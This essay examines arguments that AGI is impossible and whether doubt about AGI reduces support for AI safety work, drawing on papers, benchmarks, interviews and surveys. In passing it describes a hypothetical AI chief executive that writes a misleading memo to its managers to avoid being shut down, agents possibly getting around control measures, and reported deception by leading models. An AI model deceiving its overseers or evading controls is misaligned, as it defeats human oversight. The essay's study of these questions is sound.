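*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof would also rule out tasks machine learning can already do. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of images. The proof would then show that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks learned to do years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

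Guerzhoy traces the error to a symbol with two meanings. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the symbol as the distribution of examples of human behaviour, but in their proof it refers to any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. The proof shows that no fast method can learn all of these distributions, which did not surprise learning theorists. Human behaviour is only one of them, and it is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, make moves that the rules allow. A method could fail on most distributions and still learn human behaviour, especially if its design suits that structure, as the design of some neural networks suits photographs.

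Repairing the proof would require showing that human behaviour itself contains patterns too hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that one possible starting point is people's ability, in principle, to compute anything a computer can with pen and paper. But Guerzhoy points out that people who calculate on paper write down their intermediate steps. Examples that include these steps may be much easier to learn from. Leaving them out could make the task like guessing an encrypted message without ever seeing the key, which is impossible but reveals little about intelligence.

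*Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by van Rooij and Guest, repeats the conclusion but allows that AI may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". Sorting photographs is one such task. However, the proof has no condition that separates circumscribed tasks from general ones, so this concession does not answer the objection. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that a machine could learn to behave like a person, and that question remains open.

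#### Whether the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis matters

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many results about hard problems. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible choices. According to the hypothesis, the time any algorithm needs must grow exponentially with *n*.

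Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). The improvement is small in practice. With a million variables, √log *n* is only about 3.7, so the exponent is still in the hundreds of thousands.

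The refutation does not affect the theorem that van Rooij and colleagues borrowed. They call a problem intractable if no algorithm can solve it in a time limited by a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>, and the new algorithms are far slower than that. Popular AI (2026) noted in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation also does not show that P equals NP. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

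The refutation does weaken one informal claim by Van Rooij and colleagues, that learning human-like behaviour would take "astronomical" resources. NP-hardness alone doesn't establish how much faster the required resources grow than every fixed power of *n*, and researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for that.

#### What follows for safety if the proof is right

The proof concerns programs that behave like people, but a dangerous program does not have to. A chess engine can beat every human player with moves no human would choose. A program that broke into computer networks by equally strange means would fail Dr. Ingenia's test but could still do enormous damage.

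The theorem would also apply to alignment, because developers train chatbots partly on examples of how a considerate person would respond. If no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour across many situations, this training can't reliably produce considerate behaviour either, and van Rooij and colleagues say the errors "cannot be contained to be small". Someone who believed the theorem would have reason to want strict limits on where companies use such systems.

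### The doubters' obstacles and the results of late 2026

Doubters have pointed to specific abilities that machines lack. In 2024 van Rooij and colleagues listed planning, reasoning, problem-solving and analogy among the abilities that nobody knew how to reproduce in a computer. In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail tests that were constantly renewed, because machines could not handle text sequences that were not in their training data.

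Results in mathematics have since counted against that prediction. The algorithm in Anthropic's paper came from one of the company's internal models. On 20 November, six weeks after the date of Landgrebe and Smith's essay, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof could not have been in any training data, because nobody had found one before.

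Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a logic system with strict rules, where a computer can check each step. This reply would defend their claim about complex systems, but only if they dropped their broader claim about unfamiliar text.

Landgrebe and Smith also complain that developers tune their models to benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the answers from memory, which made them look better than they were. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which lowered models' scores. Landgrebe and Smith say that bad benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible.

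The complaint applies in part to ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, while leading models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The adaptation helped, but even the standard score is a very large gain in eight months on a test meant to defeat memorisation.

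The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the open-ended work that doubters have in mind. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported a rate of 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which still fell short on most projects.

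For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. It reported that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

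These results most weaken the argument from current progress. A researcher who could not see a path from GPT-3 to a machine scientist in 2022 would have to reconsider, given models that prove famous conjectures. The results also weaken Dreyfus's claim that machines need explicit rules, but on-screen tests can't show whether intelligence needs a body.

The two mathematical arguments are harder to test. Landgrebe and Smith make a claim about every machine that anyone will ever build, so no single success short of AGI can refute it. Whether the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues holds depends on its proof, not on benchmark results, and Guerzhoy's objection was already serious in 2024. Van Rooij and colleagues' practical forecast that performance "cannot scale up" has become less plausible. Epoch AI's findings are consistent with that forecast, but also with a technology that is still improving.

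The models' remaining weaknesses matter as much for safety work as their gains. Epoch AI found that the models chose their own output over better work by people. A company that lets such a model check its own results could miss serious mistakes, whether or not anyone builds AGI.

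## The view that doubt lowers support for safety work

Some advocates of safety work think engineers who doubt AGI is possible will neglect the problem of controlling it. Research on controlling a machine is useful only if somebody might build the machine, so a person who is sure nobody will has no reason to fund or join the research. Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, have both argued along these lines, and both think the doubters are wrong.

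### Doubt as denial

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, warned of "a kind of denialism" in the AI community, where some researchers deny that the field can ever achieve its long-term goals. He compared them to a bus driver who steers towards a cliff with all of humanity on board and promises that the fuel will run out first. The comparison fits people who keep building AI despite their doubt, but not philosophers who think AGI is impossible and have no part in building it.

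Russell gave an example the same year in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. AI100, a project that reviews the state of the field, had written that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell found this as odd as leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected tribalism, with researchers uniting against what they saw as an attack on AI.

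Russell offered no evidence for that motive, and he overstated the AI100 claim. He took it to mean that even human-level AI is impossible, but the sentence is about superhuman robots and includes the word "probably". He also complained that sceptics had not tried to explain why nobody will ever develop superintelligent AI, but Dreyfus had tried to show that computers could not match human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith, and van Rooij and colleagues, have since published detailed arguments.

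Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted 35 common objections to worrying about AI into groups. The technical objections include "Superintelligence is Impossible", and the objections about priorities include "Too Far" and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI". Yampolskiy writes that people who think superintelligence can never exist "will of course" be sceptical of its risks. He adds that most of them give superintelligence a very small probability, usually above zero, and would typically agree that it could do harm if it existed.

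Yampolskiy also describes people who accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that anyone can make it safe. They might refuse to work on control even if they expected AGI next year, so low support for control research isn't always a sign of doubt about AGI.

According to Yampolskiy, misplaced scepticism keeps resources away from safety work, much as denial of climate change delayed action by governments. He concedes that the evidence of danger from future superintelligence is weaker than the evidence of harm from existing systems, so he calls doubt about that danger "skepticism" and reserves "denial" for people who dismiss present risks. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) extended the survey and put claims of infeasibility under the heading "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion". They classified objections by the kind of mistaken thinking behind them, which assumes that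 the doubters are wrong. Neither survey measured whether doubters support safety work less than other researchers do.

### How much doubt should matter

A simple calculation shows how far doubt ought to weaken the case for control research. Suppose that the value of the research is the amount by which it lowers the chance of a catastrophe:

$$\text{value} = P(\text{AGI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{AGI}) \times \text{share of that risk the research removes}$$

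The middle term is the chance of a catastrophe if somebody builds AGI. The numbers below are invented, and the three people disagree only about whether AGI will ever exist.

| Person | Chance of AGI | Chance of catastrophe given AGI | Share of risk removed | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Doubter | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Flat denier | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

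The doubter's figure is an eighteenth of the believer's, but it is still one chance in 2,000. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that chance saves four million lives in expectation. Only someone certain that AGI is impossible has no reason to support the research.

A doubter would need to be extremely confident that AGI will not happen to dismiss this case. If the other two numbers are unchanged, someone who thinks it worthwhile to remove a one-in-a-million chance of such a catastrophe would have to put the probability of AGI below 1 in 10,000 to reject it.

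The drop matters when control research competes with other work. Suppose a project to stop criminals from misusing AI would lower the chance of an equally bad outcome by 0.002. The believer should rank control research above that project, and the doubter should rank it below. Both could still want society to do more of each, so a survey question about general support might not distinguish them.

Yampolskiy goes further and multiplies the small probability by "the infinite value of the Universe", which makes the case for safety work overwhelming for anyone who puts that probability above zero. However, the same reasoning would give infinite value to any project with a tiny chance of saving the universe, including a project to build AGI faster in the hope that it could deflect an asteroid. With a finite value, the argument is more modest, but it can rank one project above another.

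### Rutherford and the chain reaction

Russell uses an episode from nuclear physics to argue that nobody should put the probability of AGI at zero. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the proton, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell had already cited the two dates in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), in reply to people who think that superintelligent AI will never happen.

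Rutherford knew that atomic nuclei stored immense energy and doubted only that anyone could extract it. Most people who doubt AGI likewise accept that general intelligence exists in a physical object, the brain, but doubt that engineers can produce it in a machine. Russell asks what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain.

However, Russell exaggerates when he writes that the problem went from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than 24 hours. Szilard had an idea but no material that would sustain the reaction. He filed a secret patent the following year, but he didn't see that the idea would probably work until March 1939, when he demonstrated that neutrons could split uranium. Physicists who wanted to prepare for nuclear weapons would have had more than five years between the idea and that experiment.

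One famous mistake also doesn't show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible. Physicists have dismissed perpetual motion machines for much longer than Rutherford dismissed atomic power, and they have been right. In an earlier reply to sceptics, Russell conceded that the story proves nothing about AI and said that a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal risk would be enough. On that reading, the episode gives someone who flatly denies that AGI is possible a reason to raise their estimate to something like 0.05, but it doesn't give someone who doubts it a reason to move to 0.9.

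### The reply that control research is premature

A doubter who accepts the calculation can still dispute its last term, the share of the risk that research would remove. They might argue that nobody can make a system safe before knowing how it will work.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared concern about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, said in 2015 that proposing specific safety mechanisms for AGI was like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made a similar comparison, arguing that nobody could have made jet engines safe before they were invented.

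An engineer can hold this objection even while thinking that AGI is likely. If early research removed only a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, the believer's figure would fall from 0.009 to 0.00009, well below the doubter's original 0.0005. An engineer who is certain that AGI will come could therefore have less reason to support control research today than one who thinks AGI is very unlikely.

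Russell answers that when to start depends on how long preparation will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to work on a defence. He also rejects Ng's comparison because companies and governments are already spending heavily on more capable AI, whereas no one is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

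Russell's point about timing is a sound answer to anyone who objects only that AGI is far away, but the asteroid analogy is a weaker answer to Littman. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, so engineers would know what they had to deflect, but nobody in 2015 could describe the design of an AGI in comparable detail.

Yampolskiy replies to the same objection by pointing to the many papers safety researchers have published, including his own. These papers show that people can do the research now, but their number is little evidence that the methods would work on a future system. Russell's better reply is that designers need to solve the alignment problem even for fairly unintelligent systems that work among people. Developers now use alignment methods on chatbots, so researchers have something to experiment on that they lacked in 2015.

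Those experiments will help more if AGI resembles today's systems. A method doubter thinks it won't, and so has the strongest grounds for calling the work premature, since a technique for steering language models might be useless on a different kind of machine. Even Littman, who objected to designing specific mechanisms, thought it reasonable to raise awareness and explore what might happen, which leaves room for some early work.

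### What 97 researchers told an interviewer

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed machine-learning researchers and presented the main arguments about control to them. Of the participants, 75% expected AGI and 22% did not.

According to Gates's *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the 97 participants at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five came from outside recommendations. The invitation offered payment and described a study of how researchers see AI and its future, without mentioning safety. Gates recalled that fewer than 5% of the conference researchers replied, and thought that those who did were probably more sociable than average, more interested in the money or less busy. Thirty-eight of the participants were PhD students.

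Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. After the question about AGI, Gates presented two arguments using an imaginary AI chief executive and asked participants what they thought of each. In the first, about alignment, a company tells the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects. Such wishes are hard to specify, so a highly intelligent system might not do quite what its designers intended, which would be dangerous. In the second, about instrumental incentives, the AI finds that its plans fail whenever people shut it down, so it writes its managers a one-page memo that omits some of the facts to get their approval for what it is doing.

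An assistant then labelled most of the transcripts, with help from Gates. They did not do this blind, and Gates did not systematically check the labels afterwards. The analysis also generously counted people as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point. By that rule, 55 participants accepted the alignment argument and 40 did not, while 55 accepted the argument about incentives and 36 did not. But 58 people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. Excluding them would leave at most 37 who accepted it.

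Participants who rejected the alignment argument often said that developers would solve the problem as part of their normal work, or that testing would catch failures before release. Others said that people are not perfectly aligned with one another either. Participants' most common objections to the argument about incentives were that designers would not give a system goals that led to such behaviour, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Someone can hold any of these views and still expect AGI.

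Some of the doubt about AGI was not very firm. Thirty people said at some point that it would never happen, but nine of them also gave an estimate of when it would. Four of the nine said more than 200 years, three said between 50 and 200, and two said less than 50. The analysis counted all nine as expecting AGI, which left 21 doubters. The nine seem closer to the person at 0.05 in the calculation than to the one who rules AGI out.

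### Why the link looks stronger from one side

Gates found that people who accepted the two arguments were very likely to expect AGI, whereas many people who expected AGI rejected the arguments. The project showed this in graphs. It also published the correlations between the answers, and only one set of whole numbers fits both those correlations and the group totals:

| | Accepted the alignment argument | Did not accept it | Accepted the incentives argument | Did not accept it |
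|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected AGI | 46 | 26 | 49 | 23 |
| Did not expect AGI | 6 | 14 | 6 | 11 |

Of the 52 people in the table who accepted the alignment argument, 46 (88%) expected AGI. Of the 72 who expected AGI, the same 46 (64%) accepted the argument. The percentages differ because the second group is larger.

The 88% is also less striking than it seems, because 78% of everyone in this comparison expected AGI, including 65% of the 40 people who did not accept the argument. Gates suggested that expecting AGI is approximately a prerequisite for concern about its risks, but six doubters accepted the alignment argument and six accepted the argument about incentives. Their answers were consistent because Gates had asked about "highly intelligent systems", and a person can think that such systems would be dangerous while doubting that anyone will build them.

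Comparing the two rows is a better way to see how doubt relates to persuasion. The alignment argument persuaded 64% of those who expected AGI and 30% of those who did not, while the argument about incentives persuaded 68% and 35%. These differences are large, but with only 20 doubters, the true gap on alignment could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 57 percentage points.

The calculation above assumed that the believer and the doubter agreed about how dangerous AGI would be if it were built. This result suggests that most of Gates's doubters disagreed with the believers about that too, so they would have had less reason to support control research than their doubt about AGI alone implies. The result also counts against Yampolskiy's remark that people who think superintelligence impossible will typically agree that it could be harmful. Gates's doubters may have agreed that it could do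 some harm, but most did not accept the particular reasons Gates gave for expecting it.

### The question that doubters seldom heard

People can accept an argument without being willing to act on it. Gates also asked some participants whether they would work on alignment, and at first sight the answers strongly support the view that doubt lowers support for safety work. None of the doubters was interested. Among the 73 people who expected AGI, three already worked on alignment and 13 were potentially interested. The three already working on it all expected AGI within 50 years, and interest was lower among people with longer timelines.

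But Gates tended not to ask this question of people who thought AGI would never happen or who rejected the arguments, because it might frustrate them. Only five of the 21 doubters gave a usable answer, and all five said no. Of the 73 believers, 45 gave a usable answer, and 29 of those (64%) said no. If doubters were exactly as willing as believers, all five would still say no about one time in nine.

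The missing answers could bias the result in either direction. Gates may have asked the doubters who seemed most open to the subject, in which case the other 16 would have been even less interested. Or some of those 16 might have been more interested than Gates expected. Gates also asked the question more often in later interviews and worded it in several ways, so the people who answered were not all answering the same question.

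Among those who answered, people who accepted the alignment argument were almost no more willing to work on alignment than people who did not. Of those who accepted it, 32% were working on alignment or potentially interested, compared with 31% of the others. Participants who were not interested often said they had other research priorities or lacked the right skills. Those who were interested usually said they would need to learn more or have a more specific problem to work on. Practical obstacles like these could keep people out of alignment research whatever they believed about AGI.

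The analysis also counted some people who do safety work as having said no. A few participants took the question to be about safety in general and replied that they already worked on it, meaning the safety of present systems. They were grouped with those who had refused unless they also expressed interest in the long-term problem. A doubter who worked every day on making medical software more reliable would have been in the same group as one who thought all safety research was a waste of time.

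## The view that doubt redirects concern to other risks

Some people who doubt that AGI is coming still want strong safeguards. They expect harm from criminals, careless companies and faulty systems, and think research on controlling a superintelligence will do little to prevent it. If most doubters hold this view, doubt changes which risks people worry about but not how much they worry. Researchers who asked only about alignment in a survey would then mistake these doubters for people who do not care about safety.

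Several well-known writers on AI fit this description. But people who write about AI policy have already shown that they care about it, so their views don't show what most doubters think. The mid-2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) is better evidence, though its results only partly support the view.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out an influential version of the view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Such technologies transform economies, but over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work.

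Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", because intelligence is not a single quantity for ranking people, animals and machines. If AGI means the ability to do all economically valuable work, they expect it to keep receding, since people will move on to tasks that machines can't yet do. Their position is therefore closest to the claim that AGI is an incoherent concept.

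Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which people could lose control of AI. More capable systems would first gain power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings, and would then use it against human interests. Alignment researchers concentrate on the second step, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. An alignment researcher would try to give the agent the right goals. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, the company would give the agent access to only one account, halt it automatically if payments exceed a limit, and make its payments reversible. These measures can work whatever the agent's goals are, as long as it cannot get around them, but people who fear superintelligence doubt that this condition would hold.

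Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rely mainly on spam filters and browser security to stop fraud. They are "not against model alignment" and credit it with making chatbots less harmful and less biased.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question. They argue that a system that pursued its goal as literally as the crane scheduler in the earlier example would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This argument works only if systems behave the same way in tests as they do later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers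 can address.

They would also reject the calculation that multiplied the chance of AGI by the chance of catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but nobody has comparable records or a precise model for AI catastrophes. In their view, a doubter's estimate of 0.05 and a believer's estimate of 0.9 are both personal judgements that should not determine policy.

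#### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. They divide resilience policies into four groups and say the first three would help however AI develops.

| Aim | Examples | If AI could become superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
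| Build the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, transparency rules | Still helps |
| Prepare specific defences | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
| Spread AI and its oversight widely | Open models, more competition, several regulators | Might make AI harder to control |

A doubter and a believer could agree on the first three rows. The fourth conflicts with nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation because it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if the limits failed. Someone who expects an uncontrollable superintelligence may think those limits are essential. Rejecting the idea of superintelligence does lower support for this one kind of safety policy.

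The journalist Derek Thompson challenged Kapoor and Narayanan in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, he accepted their argument about slow economic change but thought AI's risks might justify extraordinary government action, such as restricting what companies can release. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they agree that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker need not wait for organisations to change. The danger then depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI. They warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and recommend AI-assisted security testing for them and better screening of orders for synthetic biology.

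Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have done little to build resilience. This is a serious problem for their position, since a country that followed only their advice against restrictions would have neither restrictions nor resilience. They answer that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept this position as AI has advanced. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan said "We're not AI skeptics" and that their framework would hold unless something broke the pattern of gradual change, such as AI that automates research on AI. In November they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, STABL, that will look for early signs of this. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026),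 describes alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences and resilience as the most neglected part.

### Gary Marcus on unreliable systems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that current methods will lead to AGI. In his New York Times essay *How to Rethink A.I.*, he argues that the human mind uses different tools for different problems, whereas language models use a single statistical approach for everything and "wind up unreliable as a result", and he calls for a new approach. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he predicted that nobody would build AGI in 2026 or 2027.

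Marcus has also campaigned for regulation. In May 2023 he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate and urged politicians to consider it. Marcus proposed a safety review before companies release a system widely, like the one for new medicines. A column listed on his Communications of the ACM author page describes some AI systems as "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society".

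The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) summarises Marcus as believing that generative AI is too flawed to be transformative. He can hold this belief and still give that warning, because unreliability matters more to some users than to others. A hospital needs correct answers, so a system that invents facts is of limited use there and is dangerous if the staff trust it. A propagandist can use the same system without caring whether its output is true. Better reliability would therefore weaken the case for regulation in the hospital but not the case for guarding against propaganda.

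Marcus's doubt and this support for regulation could both come from the observation that language models make mistakes nobody can predict, so the doubt may not cause the support.

Many researchers may, like Marcus, doubt that current methods will lead to AGI and also favor caution. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of the AAAI respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. On another question, 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% must have held both opinions. But the question about priorities made respondents choose between caution and pursuing AGI, and someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy might choose caution only because the alternative seems pointless.

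### The argument that talk of AGI is a distraction

Some critics think warnings about AGI are themselves harmful. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that people should focus on the real harms of AI instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Earlier that year, Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues had made a similar objection to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. They wanted regulators to deal with exploited workers, data taken without permission and the concentration of power in a few companies.

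Critics also suspect that the warnings suit the companies that make them. An essay in Undark argues that a company gives up far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm its products already do. This may be true, but a company's motive for describing a risk doesn't show whether the risk is real.

Journal editors and legislators have also made this argument. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*, the UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers, but also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

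In September 2026, Amber Sinha wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that month. Sinha says one trigger was a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. A security breach is a present harm, so concern about AI safety does not always draw attention away from such harms.

A person can accept the distraction argument without doubting AGI. Someone who expects AGI in ten years might still think that biased policing deserves more of a regulator's time today. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible might not mind if others study it, as long as this doesn't take money from more useful work. So a doubter who opposes control research may do so because they think resources are limited, as well as because they doubt AGI.

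*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported. Attention to current harms did not fall as discussion of existential risk increased, and in some cases it grew. This is evidence against one concern having replaced the other. But interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT's release, and attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the warnings about extinction.

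Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue for the opposite effect, because news of one danger makes people more alert to similar ones. They present this as a matter of logic, but experiments are needed to test whether it happens.

### Three experiments on distraction

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested both ideas on members of the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they recruited 10,800 people through an online panel in the first half of 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments all lived in the United States, and half of those in the second lived in the United Kingdom.

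Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another saw headlines about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw headlines about benefits. The control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks and immediate harms.

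If existential warnings distract people from immediate harms, the group that read the warnings should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings. The *p* value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted *p* |
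|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
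| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risks seem more plausible but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only result that points clearly towards distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. That result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

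The evidence for Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's idea is also limited. In the first experiment, warnings about extinction made immediate harms seem more plausible too, but in the third experiment the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

These results count against a simple kind of distraction, in which a person who starts to worry about extinction stops worrying about bias. But participants could give every risk the highest rating, whereas legislatures have limited time and funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are what concern critics such as Bender and Gebru. The experiments also varied what people read, not whether they expected AGI, so they can't show what doubters worry about.

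### What researchers in the UCL survey worried about

The UCL survey measured both beliefs about AGI and worries about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. They randomly selected 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors and emailed them in June 2024. They offered no payment and ran the survey only in English. Of the 7,595 people who started it, 5,318 finished. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. The published response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started.

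In the survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The survey also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three. Ananya Karanam did most of the sorting and acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgement.

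The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control (4.0%) and existential risk (3.4%) were less common. One researcher dismissed the idea of a superintelligence that goes rogue and worried instead about how people use "way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit".

O'Donovan and colleagues then compared researchers who thought AGI inevitable with those who did not:

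| Greatest worry | Believers | Doubters |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |

If the people who answered this question split on AGI as the whole sample did, about 1,900 were believers and 890 were doubters. Roughly 90 doubters would then have named hype, and only about nine would have named existential risk or alignment.

Even among believers, the great majority named something other than existential risk or alignment. The share who named neither is 95% if the 5% covers both categories together, but could be as low as about 90% if it applies to each separately.

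#### Do doubters worry more about present harms?

Doubters named privacy less than half as often as believers did, the opposite of what we would expect if doubt redirects concern to the harms AI already causes. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 51 categories and five ways of dividing the sample, there were up to 255 possible comparisons, and about 13 would be expected to pass the usual significance test by luck. But a privacy gap this large would arise by luck only about once in 50,000 comparisons.

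O'Donovan and colleagues report no difference between believers and doubters on bias, misinformation or jobs. They did not publish every comparison, so small differences may exist. They also did not adjust for country, age or field, any of which might help explain the gap on privacy.

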